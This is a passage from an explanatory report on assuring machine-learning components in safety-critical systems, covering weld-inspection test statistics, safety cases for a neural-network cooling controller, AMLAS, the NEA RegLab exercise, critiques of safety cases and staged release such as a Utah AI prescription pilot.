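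The arithmetic assumes that the defects are independent. If the 29 images show only five wormholes from different angles, the test has closer to five independent results than 29, and a model that detects 90% of defects would pass about 59% of the time. The arithmetic also assumes that the sample represents the welds the model will inspect. If the sample contains 26 pores and only three cases of lack of fusion, finding all three of those cases is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37% for that type. To make the full claim for each of the three types, the developer needs at least 29 defects of each, or 87 in total. The plan should also state the smallest defect that counts, because large ones are easier to find.

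Good manufacturing makes such samples hard to collect. If one weld in 200 had an actionable defect, the developer would expect to inspect 5,800 welds to find 29. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic images when training examples are scarce. Synthetic images are riskier in testing than in training, because a model might recognise artificial defects by features that real ones lack. EASA prefers real test data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, and the same rule would suit welds.

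The two AI components also need a joint test. An actionable defect reaches the radiographer only if the first component finds it and the second doesn't call it acceptable. If each component succeeds 90% of the time and their errors are independent, only 81% of actionable defects reach the radiographer, which is below the target.

### Missed defects against false alarms

A detection target needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flagged every weld would detect 100% of defects and pass the 90% test but be useless. Developers usually balance detection against false alarms by setting a score above which the model flags an image. ONR advises dutyholders to consider this balance when they write the specification.

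Suppose a project has 10,000 weld images, of which 100 show actionable defects. With a low threshold, the model might find 98 of the defects and wrongly flag 20% of the other images. The radiographer would review 2,078 images, and two defects would be missed. With a higher threshold, the model might find 90 defects and wrongly flag 2% of the other images. The radiographer would review 288 images, but ten defects would be missed. Both thresholds meet a 90% detection target, so the target alone gives no reason to choose the safer one.

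Periodic review of cleared images would catch few of those ten defective welds. If the radiographer checks a random 5% of the cleared images, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The review might eventually reveal that the model is missing defects, but most of the defective welds would stay in place. The safety argument has to rely on other safeguards, such as a pressure test, or on a higher detection rate. The dutyholder also has to compare the AI with the alternatives, so testing radiographers on the same images would help. If radiographers find 97% of defects, a model that only just meets the industry standard makes inspection worse.

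The proposal had a more basic problem with false alarms. According to ONR, the developers trained and tested the models only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how often a model misses a defect, but not how often it flags a sound weld. To estimate the radiographer's workload or the savings, the developers would need a separate test set of sound welds, with its own sample size and limit on false alarms.

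### Why testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. No test can demonstrate this, for the same arithmetical reason as in the weld example. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so λT must be at least ln 20, or about 3. The developer therefore needs about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 342,000 years on one test rig or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. If there is a single failure, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. The developer must also restart the count after any retraining that could change the model's behaviour.

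Testing can support less ambitious claims. To show a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, a developer needs 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on 100 rigs. That rate is the usual aviation target for major failures, the most severe that level C covers. It is also about the lowest rate that Penny and colleagues thought testing could convincingly support for conventional software. EASA's limit at level C is therefore close to the point where testing stops being practical, whether or not that is why EASA chose it.

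Even these hours count only if the test resembles real use. In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) warns that evaluators may be unable to generalise from particular tests of AI components, partly because models are sensitive to small changes in input and depend on their training data in complex ways, and because the systems change rapidly. Simulation can produce many hours of testing at low cost, but a million hours in clear weather provide very little evidence of how a system will perform in storms.

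### What developers use instead

One alternative is to accept a less reliable model and rely on the surrounding system to stop its dangerous errors. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a conventional guard fails to stop one such error in 100,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous output takes effect once in a billion hours. The developer can support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free hours and the second by analysing the guard's design, which is much easier to analyse than a neural network. The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. If a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor that feeds both the model and the guard, makes the guard miss one dangerous error in 1,000, the combined rate is about 100 times higher than calculated.

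Developers can also make a narrower claim. It is hard to show that the weld model finds 90% of actionable defects in all welds, but easier to show it for pores at least one millimetre wide in one type of steel, on images from one scanner. The system must then recognise when it is outside those conditions. EASA requires applicants to specify how the component will monitor its operational design domain and detect inputs outside its data. The detector is part of the evidence, so it needs its own criterion and test.

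A third approach, generalisation bounds, uses mathematics to limit how much worse a model can be on new data than in development. EASA asks applicants for such bounds and gives a formula as an example. Let *n* be the number of training examples, *d* a measure of how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit, called its VC dimension, and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The gap between the error rate in training and the true error rate is then less than

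√[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*]

For a fairly simple model with *d* = 1,000 and 100,000 training examples, the gap at 95% confidence could be as large as 23 percentage points. A model that was wrong on 1% of its training data might be wrong on 24% of new data. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 million examples, and large neural networks can have much higher values of *d*. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean concluded in a 2020 study that bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

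A separate test set gives a much tighter bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, about 15,000 independent test examples are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate, however complicated the model is. EASA accepts this approach for now but notes that it requires a large test set. The approach also doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures, because a margin of one in 100 is far larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

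EASA set up MLEAP partly to find better guarantees. The project ran from 2022 to 2024 and, as EASA describes it, studied generalisation, data quality and robustness. Researchers tested methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and visual inspection for maintenance. The final report, published in May 2024, recommends a development process that puts the W into practice. EASA had issued its guidance two months earlier, so its pessimism about bounds rests on the Daedalean study rather than on MLEAP's final results. The guidance left open the possibility that applicants would soon have tighter bounds. Until an applicant can show a bound tight enough for its own model, a reviewer should give more weight to the independent test. In the United States too, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*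 (2026) still reports uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Criteria that let bad models pass

An overall average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a speech recogniser for air traffic control transcribes 10,000 messages, 100 of them from pilots with an accent that is rare in the training data. If it gets half of those 100 wrong and everything else right, it still scores 99.5%. EASA mentions accents as something representative data should cover, but including them in the test won't expose the weakness if the criterion applies only to the total score. Each group or condition that matters for safety needs its own limit and enough examples to test it.

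Reusing test data is harder to notice, because it can happen without anyone copying a file. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data point with the training or validation sets. A developer could satisfy this literally by filming 50 landings and dividing the frames at random, but almost every test frame would have a near-identical frame in the training data, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. The model could score well by memorising those 50 landings and still fail on the next one. The developer should keep all frames from each landing in one set, and preferably reserve some airports for the test alone. Similarly, all images of one weld should be in the same set.

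Developers can also undermine a sound criterion by changing it after they see the results. Suppose a team plans to test a model on 29 weld defects, and the model misses one. The table allows one miss in 46, so the team adds 17 more defects. The model misses another, so the team adds 15 more, because two misses are allowed in 61. Each step matches a valid plan in the table, but the team has given itself three chances to pass. A model with a true detection rate of 90% would pass about 9% of the time, almost twice the risk that the criterion allows. The team should have chosen one plan at the start and recorded it with the reviewer, along with the threshold for flagging a defect and the rules for excluding a bad image.

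## Making and challenging the safety case

Someone has to explain why a detection rate, an inspection record and a set of training logs together show that a plant is safe enough, and whoever decides on approval has to judge whether that explanation is sound. In British nuclear regulation, the explanation is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

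A safety case has three kinds of parts: claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines them for AI. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this valve never closes completely". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument is the easiest part to leave out, because a claim followed by a thick test report can look complete without one.

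ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a simple example that Adelard drew up for an earlier British sandbox. The top claim was that a system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Nobody can test that directly, so Adelard replaced it with the claim that the system meets its requirements. The replacement works only if meeting the requirements would make the system acceptable, which Adelard wrote down as a separate claim that needs its own support. It also split the claim about requirements into one about the present and one about the future. AI makes both the separate claim and the claim about the future harder to support. A trained model's requirements are usually incomplete, so it may meet all of them and still be dangerous, and a model that meets them today may stop doing so when its data change.

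### A small case for a cooling controller

Suppose a tank of liquid radioactive waste heats itself and must stay below 80°C. A neural network adjusts the cooling-water valve, because it keeps the temperature steadier than the old controller did and so puts less stress on the pipes. The guard is a mechanical stop that keeps the valve at least 30% open, whatever the network's output. The monitor has its own temperature sensor. At 60°C it disconnects the network, opens the valve fully and gives control back to the old controller.

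The top claim is that the tank stays below 80°C as long as a pump is running and the cooling water is no warmer than 25°C. The table lists the claims that support it, with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The valve stays at least 30% open | Inspection of the stop; a test in which the network requests full closure | The stop works loose |
| At 30% open, the tank warms by at most 2°C an hour | Heat calculation; a test on the real tank | The test took place in winter, with colder water |
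| The monitor acts within a minute of the tank reaching 60°C | Code review, tests, sensor calibration | The sensor sits in a cool part of the tank |
| Full flow cools the tank | Calculation; plant records | Deposits have built up on the cooling coils |
| The network cannot disable the monitor or guard | Separate sensor, power supply and wiring | The network wears out the valve that the monitor needs |
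| The network controls the temperature better than the old controller | A trial of both | The trial avoided start-up, which the old controller handles well |

At 2°C an hour, the tank takes at least ten hours to go from 60°C to 80°C, and the monitor needs one minute. If its sensor reads 5°C too low, seven and a half hours still remain. The main advantage of this part of the argument is that it doesn't require the network to be right. The drawback, as Adelard points out, is that limits on the output would justify a random number generator equally well. The dutyholder therefore also needs the last claim, to show that the AI is worth having.

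Wear on the valve is easy to overlook. Adelard warns that AI controllers may be oversensitive to noise in their inputs and cause oscillations when the signal is otherwise steady. A valve that moves thousands of times a day may eventually jam, and then the monitor can detect the danger but can't act on it. A bypass valve that only the monitor controls would solve this.

Adelard thinks a dutyholder can make three high-level claims about an AI component's failures. The tank illustrates one of them, that other parts of the system will stop the failures from causing harm. The dutyholder could instead claim that the failures are harmless in themselves, or that the AI prevents greater risks than it creates. A real case may need a different claim for each hazard. Physical limits give the simplest arguments. Participants in the earlier sandbox discussed an AI-controlled robot in a glovebox, a sealed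 enclosure for handling radioactive material. The evidence they suggested included a comparison of the greatest force the robot's arms can exert with the force the glovebox can withstand. If the arms are too weak to break the glovebox, the dutyholder needs no claim about the AI for that hazard.

### What monitors can support

The tank's monitor is convincing because a cheap sensor can detect danger by measuring a single quantity. Few AI applications have such a simple indicator of danger. Adelard distinguishes monitors by whether they track the AI's environment, its internal state or its output, and finds limits in each type.

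An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the operational design domain. This check is simple for water temperature but hard for a camera image, because "adequate lighting" has no obvious threshold. Developers can train a detector to recognise unfamiliar images, but it learns from the same data as the model and may share its blind spots. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. It may be easier to change the environment, for instance by installing lamps and checking that they are on.

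A health monitor checks the model's internal state, often a confidence score. Adelard says nobody should interpret such a score as a probability or use it in a reliability calculation. The score usually comes from the model itself, so the monitor can't detect an error when the model is confidently wrong.

A behaviour monitor keeps the AI's output within a range that engineers know to be safe. A narrower range is easier to justify in a safety case but gives up more of the AI's benefit. Normal operation also has to stay within the conditions where the AI is effective. Developers know the limits of those conditions only roughly, because a model can fail unexpectedly within them.

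Any monitor also needs a fallback that can take control from the AI. For the tank, this is the old controller. Where the AI does something no conventional system can, the fallback is usually a person, who may have had little recent practice at the task.

A check can also catch one kind of error and miss another. In ONR's later sandbox, one proposal used AI to pick out particular items from nuclear waste, a job people now do by eye. A conventional gamma detector would then verify the radioactivity of the items the AI had picked out. This would catch items picked out wrongly, but not those the AI overlooked, unless the detector also scanned the rest of the waste. A reviewer who saw "independent gamma check" on a diagram could easily miss this gap. The AI's detection rate was about 80%, so it would overlook about 200 out of 1,000 such items.

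### AMLAS, stage by stage

When safety depends on the model itself, the dutyholder needs an argument about how developers built and tested it. In 2021 the University of York published a method for making this argument, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages has activities to carry out, records to keep and an argument pattern for the developer to complete. Together, the completed patterns form the part of the safety case that covers the machine-learning component. Participants in ONR's later sandbox considered AMLAS alongside approaches from medicine.

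A waste-sorting model could go through the stages as follows, again with invented figures:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers analyse the hazards of the whole sorting system and decide which safety requirements fall on the model. If a scan of every full container catches most mistakes, the model might be allowed to overlook one item in 50.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns that allowance into measurable performance and robustness. The model must find 98% of items at least 3 cm long, including when they are partly hidden or one lamp has failed. The team also argues that these requirements are sufficient.
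3. **Data.** The team specifies what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It then collects separate sets for development, for its own tests and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, choose one using their own test data, and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** People with enough independence from the developers check the model against every safety requirement, using data the developers have never seen.
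6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model and test the whole system in realistic situations. They also show that it copes with the model's known errors and with unfamiliar inputs.

EASA's W-shaped process uses much of the same evidence, so a developer need not collect it twice. Unlike EASA's process, AMLAS requires the developer to explain at each stage why the evidence is enough. A reviewer can challenge the explanation, for example by asking why 200 images with a failed lamp are enough when lamps fail in several ways.

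AMLAS does not supply the numbers, and it starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. If engineers forgot, when writing them, that workers sometimes tip in wet waste, the team could build a careful argument for a model that was never trained or tested on wet items. York has a companion method, SACE, for the whole system. A busy team may also fill in a ready-made pattern without considering whether it fits.

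### Arguing ALARP without a failure rate

An ALARP argument normally starts with an estimate of the risk, which the dutyholder uses to judge whether the cost of a further measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For a neural network, nobody can estimate that risk with much confidence.

One solution is to cap how often the monitor has to act. Suppose the tank's monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the network drove the tank to 60°C every day, the tank would overheat about once in three years. The dutyholder can require that the network stay disconnected after a trip until an engineer has found the cause, and that staff connect it no more than twice a year. Then, even if the network failed every time it was connected, the tank would overheat only about once in 500 years. An alarm with a separate sensor would give operators about ten hours to act. If they failed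 to act once in 100 times, the tank would overheat about once in 50,000 years.

The dutyholder can also check whether the unknown rate affects the decision. Suppose the alarm costs £50,000 and the harm from overheating is valued at £100 million. If the monitor has to act twice a year, the alarm prevents about £198,000 of expected harm annually and pays for itself within months. If the monitor has to act 100 times less often, the alarm prevents about £2,000 a year, or £40,000 over 20 years. It then costs slightly more than the benefit, but not grossly more, so the dutyholder should fit it in both cases and doesn't need to know the failure rate to decide. If the decision does change within the plausible range, the cautious course is to assume the worse rate. ONR also suggests extra protection during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better.

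Tolerable risk is not enough for ALARP, because another option might be safer. ONR expects dutyholders to compare the AI with the alternatives over the system's whole life. The waste-sorting proposal would do badly on accuracy alone, since the manual process, with its gamma checks, sends no items to the wrong place. The argument for it has to rest on other benefits, such as keeping workers away from radiation and emptying old buildings sooner. These benefits can be large, but they are easy to exaggerate because they are years away and the people who estimate them usually want the project to go ahead.

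Adelard adds the risk of recovering from a failure, which is easy to forget. If a robot breaks down in a highly radioactive room, a worker who has to retrieve it could receive as much radiation as the robot had spared workers over months.

### Three documents for the same decision

Regulators elsewhere review different documents. An applicant for a US power reactor licence submits a safety analysis report, which describes the site and plant and analyses a set of accidents. NRC staff compare it with the regulations and with a standard review plan that covers the plant subject by subject. In aviation, the applicant and the regulator agree which rules apply and how the applicant will show compliance with each one. The applicant then produces the records and signs a statement that it has complied. Most aviation regulation therefore does not require a safety case, although the British air traffic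 rules that Penny and colleagues describe did call for an argument.

| | British nuclear safety case | US safety analysis report | Aviation showing of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant has to show | Risks are ALARP | The plant meets the regulations and withstands the specified accidents | The product meets each applicable rule and objective |
| Who chooses the structure | Mostly the licensee | Mostly the regulator | Mostly the rules and standards |
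| What it catches best in AI | Hazards peculiar to this use | A plant that cannot survive the AI's failure | Skipped steps and missing records |
| What it can miss | Anything the author overlooked or left out | Bad advice from AI with no formal safety role | Hazards that no objective covers |

The American approach suits AI better than its age suggests. When applicants analyse an accident such as a broken coolant pipe, they generally have to assume that a safety component also fails. The NRC also expects them to consider whether one software fault could disable several protection channels at once. Four channels running identical neural networks would have this weakness. An AI that advises operators is a harder case. If the accident analysis does not rely on it, reviewers may pay it little attention, even though bad advice could delay operator actions that the analysis does rely on.

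Aviation's fixed objectives make it harder for an applicant to skip an awkward subject, but they can produce empty compliance, as with structural coverage for neural networks. The regimes also differ less in practice than on paper. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, describes companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case regulators. For an AI component, a sensible combination is for the applicant to write an argument for the particular system and for the reviewer to check it against a list of subjects that someone else wrote.

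### The Nuclear Energy Agency's mock case

The most international attempt to write a safety case for AI in a reactor is the RegLab project, run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). It is a regulatory sandbox like ONR's, but the proposal is hypothetical. The first report came out in April 2026. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists supporting organisations from seven countries, including the American, British, Canadian and Japanese regulators.

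The imaginary system would examine live data from a nuclear plant and flag anomalies. Participants developed a problem statement into a use case, then wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons) and environmental protection. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they examined the mock case in two workshops. About 30 people attended the one in Toronto in October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

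The participants concluded that the system could detect faults earlier, improve safety margins and reduce costs, but that it remains difficult to justify technically. They considered explainability important but insufficient where the safety consequences are high. For example, an anomaly detector might correctly identify the vibration reading that triggered its alarm, but the alarm could still be false. Adelard is more sceptical, because it thinks current methods do not produce explanations that are both correct and understandable to operators. The participants wanted several layers of protection, including hybrid models in which fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output. They also wanted independent checks on the data and tight limits to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for.

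The participants' discussion of operating margins is the most useful for anyone writing a real safety case. If the detector only adds warnings and staff keep up their other checks, a missed anomaly leaves the plant about as safe as it was without the detector. Participants also considered using AI to justify running closer to the plant's operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for that use. The operator would then be relying on the absence of a warning, so a missed anomaly would remove part of the safety margin. This use needs a much stronger case, even though the software could be identical.

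The exercise left large gaps. Participants recommended working groups to develop standards for verifying AI, practical boundaries for its use, ways to manage the remaining risk, training, and consistent descriptions of data. They also raised the legal question of whether access to live plant data could change what people expect of regulators and who is responsible when something goes wrong, since regulators might gain such access.

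Verma and Williams observed in 2025 that the few published attempts to apply safety cases to AI in such industries were limited in scope and the examples they cited used hypothetical systems. The NEA's exercise is broader, but its system is also hypothetical. Without a real model, participants could discuss what evidence they would want but not whether a developer could produce it. The project has continued, and about 40 people from eight countries met in Korea in May 2026, according to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop*.

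### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In papers such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), her main criticism is that they encourage confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away signs that it isn't. Reviewers are at risk too, because they read the argument in the author's order and may adopt the author's way of thinking when they should be challenging it.

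Confirmation bias has many ways to enter an AI safety case, because the developer chooses which model to submit, which test conditions to report and which failures to dismiss as outside the operational design domain. Each choice can look reasonable to an honest person who believes in the system. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

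Leveson (2014) prefers required processes, arguing in a mailing-list discussion that they are not subject to confirmation bias because the applicant doesn't select what to tell the regulator and can't ignore negative evidence. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University was unconvinced, and asked in the same discussion why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft don't suffer from it "in spades" (Ladkin, 2014).

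A required process can force an applicant to ask a question, but people still choose the assumptions behind the answer. Aviation's process required Boeing to assess what would happen if the 737 MAX's new flight control software failed. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Two crews did not, and 346 people died in the crashes of 2018 and 2019. Leveson is right, though, that a fixed list of questions makes it harder to avoid one altogether, and a safety-case regime can adopt such a list.

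Safety-case specialists have responded by making writers record the reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support it. If the tank's valve closes completely during a test, that rebuts the first claim in the table. If the heating test took place in winter, the claim about the warming rate may still be true, but the test no longer shows it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends showing undercutting defeaters in the structure of the case. The writer then answers each one with new claims or evidence, or explains why it doesn't apply. The templates also suggest building a counter-case to refute the claim. Whoever builds it succeeds by finding faults, so the same bias then works against the system.

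It helps to search for different kinds of doubt in turn. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three categories from Bloomfield and Rushby and adds a fourth. For the tank, the reviewer would ask:

- whether the top claim really follows from the claims below it (it doesn't say what happens if every pump stops);
- whether the evidence is good enough (one test of the stop may not be);
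- whether a step that is logically valid is also true here (separate wiring does not make the valve independent of the network);
- whether the world outside might change (a hot summer could warm the cooling water above 25°C).

The quality of a list of defeaters depends on who writes it, because an author can fill it with doubts that are easy to answer. The same paper therefore calls for challengers from inside and outside the developer's organisation, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

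### Nimrod and the paper exercise

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot air duct. The aircraft had a recent safety case that should have identified the danger. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025).

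According to the review, the people who wrote the safety case assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, so they treated their task as documenting its safety. They left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet the project team accepted the case as finished. An independent adviser supported the work without having read the reports.

That last failure matters most for AI, because independent challenge is the usual safeguard against a bad safety case, and Nimrod nominally had it. An independent reviewer adds protection only if they read the evidence, understand it and can stop the project. Few people yet know both machine learning and reactor operation well enough, so a dutyholder may be tempted to appoint someone who has the right title but knows only one of the two fields. It would be better to have two reviewers, one from each field, working together.

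Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, more accessible cases, written by people close to the system, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Length was always a poor sign of quality, and it is an even poorer one now that a language model can draft hundreds of fluent pages in an afternoon. A better test is what changed because of the case. The case for the cooling controller led to a bypass valve, a limit on reconnecting the network and a separate alarm. If a team cannot name any such change, either the first design needed none or the case was a formality.

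### How much doubt to allow for

Even an honest and well-reviewed argument can be wrong, and regulators rarely put a number on that possibility. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much it matters. Suppose an applicant argues that the chance of an accident on each mission is one in a million, and the regulator is 90% sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, the regulator knows nothing about the risk and must allow for the worst, which is that an accident is certain. The chance of an accident is then

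0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

or one in ten. The doubt about the argument swamps the number the argument was supposed to prove.

Experience reduces the doubt. If a system has completed 1,000 missions safely, it can't be one that always fails. Assuming that the risk is the same on every mission, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about one in 1,000, which a system would survive for 1,000 missions about 37% of the time. The chance of an accident on the next mission is now about

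(0.1 × 0.37 × 0.001) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.00004

or one in 25,000. That is far better than one in ten, though still 40 times the applicant's figure. The reasoning favours starting with few missions and small consequences, because the risk is least certain at the start. It also assumes that nobody retrains the model in the meantime.

The 10% is the weak point, because someone has to choose it. Strigini stressed in a later talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), that expensive analyses often prove wrong even when nobody has acted in bad faith. He and his colleagues want regulators to study how often past claims of each kind failed, and to doubt new claims accordingly. Hardly any such history exists for AI in safety functions, so for now the figure will be a guess, and a regulator should check whether the decision would still hold with a more pessimistic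 figure.

Practitioners are wary of such numbers. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), ten of 19 interviewees said quantitative results were hard to interpret, such as whether a confidence of 0.82 is enough to deploy a system. Nine worried that different assessors would reach different results. Bishop and colleagues' calculation is still useful because it doesn't require an accurate confidence figure. At 99% confidence, the first answer would be one in 100, which is still far too weak to support a claim of one in a million.

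### Whether safety cases improve safety

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who specialize in the method, acknowledge that some criticisms are credible, including the one about confirmation bias. They reject others, such as the assumption that developers always write the case at the end. They also point out that it is unknown whether most safety activities work and are worth their cost. The lack of proof is therefore no reason to prefer a prescriptive regime, whose benefits are equally hard to isolate.

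Accident records can't easily show whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. But at about the same time, it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and companies changed their equipment and management. If accidents fell afterwards, it would be hard to say how much of the fall was due to safety cases. In the nuclear industry and aviation, the worst accidents are so rare that comparing regulatory regimes would take decades.

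A smaller experiment would be feasible. A regulator could take a finished safety case for an AI component and plant a dozen known faults in it, such as test images that also appear in the training data or a monitor that shares a sensor with the model. Some teams of reviewers would get the case alone, some would also get a list of defeaters, and others would get the same evidence arranged as a compliance checklist. Comparing how many faults each team found would show which documents help reviewers notice them, though it would not prove that any method prevents accidents.

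## Releasing the system in stages

A system has almost no service record when it first goes live, so approval rests on tests and analysis that may be wrong. Bishop and colleagues' calculation showed why it helps to start with few uses and small consequences. In a staged release, the approver first permits a narrow use under close checking, then widens it as evidence from real operation comes in.

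Aviation used staged release for twin-engined airliners long before machine learning. Until 1985, the FAA generally kept them within 60 minutes of an airport. It then allowed 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 20,000 hours, and from 1988 it allowed 180 minutes if the rate was no more than about once in 50,000 hours. Nuclear operators likewise raise a new reactor's power in steps and test the plant at each level. With a trained model, the stages usually differ in how much of its work a person checks.

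### Four steps and their conditions

In the first stage, called shadow running, the system receives real inputs, but staff continue with the existing process and never see its output. Next, the system advises a person, who checks every case before anything happens. In the third stage, the system acts by itself and a person checks every case afterwards. Eventually, people check only a sample. The conditions in the table are illustrative.

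| Step | Entry condition | Exit condition | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The installed system has passed its formal tests | Error rate below the limit over an agreed number of cases, with a quota of hard ones | A dangerous output that nobody can explain sends the model back to its developers |
| Advice, with every case checked first | Written release for first live use; trained checkers | Error rate of the AI's own advice below the limit; checkers catch planted errors | A dangerous error gets past a checker |
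| Action, with every case checked afterwards | Staff can undo an error before it does serious harm | No serious harm; error rate below a stricter limit | Serious harm, or reviews that fall behind schedule |
| Action, with samples checked | The sample can reveal an unacceptable error rate within a stated time | None, because any wider use needs a new gate | More errors in the sample than a number fixed in advance |

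Shadow running carries little risk and exposes the model to real inputs, which may differ from its test data. But it only compares the model with the existing process, so if staff and the model miss the same kind of fault, the record won't show the error. Someone should therefore independently determine the correct answer for some of the cases. Shadow running also can't show how people will behave once they see the model's advice.

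Checking a decision afterwards makes sense only if the review comes before the harm. A physician who later finds that a patient is using the wrong skin cream can tell the patient to stop, but a review after a collision comes too late to prevent it.

Moving the system to the next stage should require the approver's written decision. The supervisor on duty should be able to move it back without one, restoring full checking at once and explaining later.

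### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and that the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. These limits narrow the conditions in which the AI operates and should keep most mistakes mild.

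ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
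3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. These differences affect safety because a patient could use the wrong cream for a day under one version and a week under the other. The binding terms are in the protocol attached to the company's contract with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow that protocol and all parties to sign any change. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

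To enter the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Each transition is therefore a real approval gate, because a body outside the company decides whether to allow it. Neither news account includes a condition for returning to an earlier stage, which is the main gap in the published design.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

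### What clean records would prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. If the AI's true error rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3%. In general, *n* clean cases rule out rates above about 3/*n*, so 500 clean cases lower the limit to 0.6%, and about 3,000 lower it to 0.1%. As in the weld test, the cases must be independent and representative of later ones. The physicians must also notice every error.

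The pilot's actual pass mark, 95% physician agreement on the first 100 prescriptions, is much looser. An AI with five disagreements passes, but its true disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. An AI with a long-run agreement rate of only 93% has a 29% chance of passing. Two good dermatologists may choose different creams, so a disagreement is not always an error. Reviewers should therefore separately record the prescriptions they consider unsafe, and those need a stricter limit.

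The requirement of no serious adverse events adds only limited evidence that the system is safe. If one patient in 2,000 had a serious reaction, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none among 500 patients. During the first stage, physicians also stop bad prescriptions before anyone uses them, so an absence of harm partly reflects their review.

A few unsuitable prescriptions in 100 may still be tolerable in a pilot for mild acne and topical drugs while physicians are reviewing every case. The same results would not be nearly good enough for an AI that prescribed blood thinners.

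### How often a sample would catch a problem

By the third stage, the system may be issuing many more prescriptions with much less checking. Suppose it issues 200 a week, 1% of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The chance that the week's sample contains at least one wrong prescription is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The table gives the result for other sample sizes, and for a physician who notices only half the errors.

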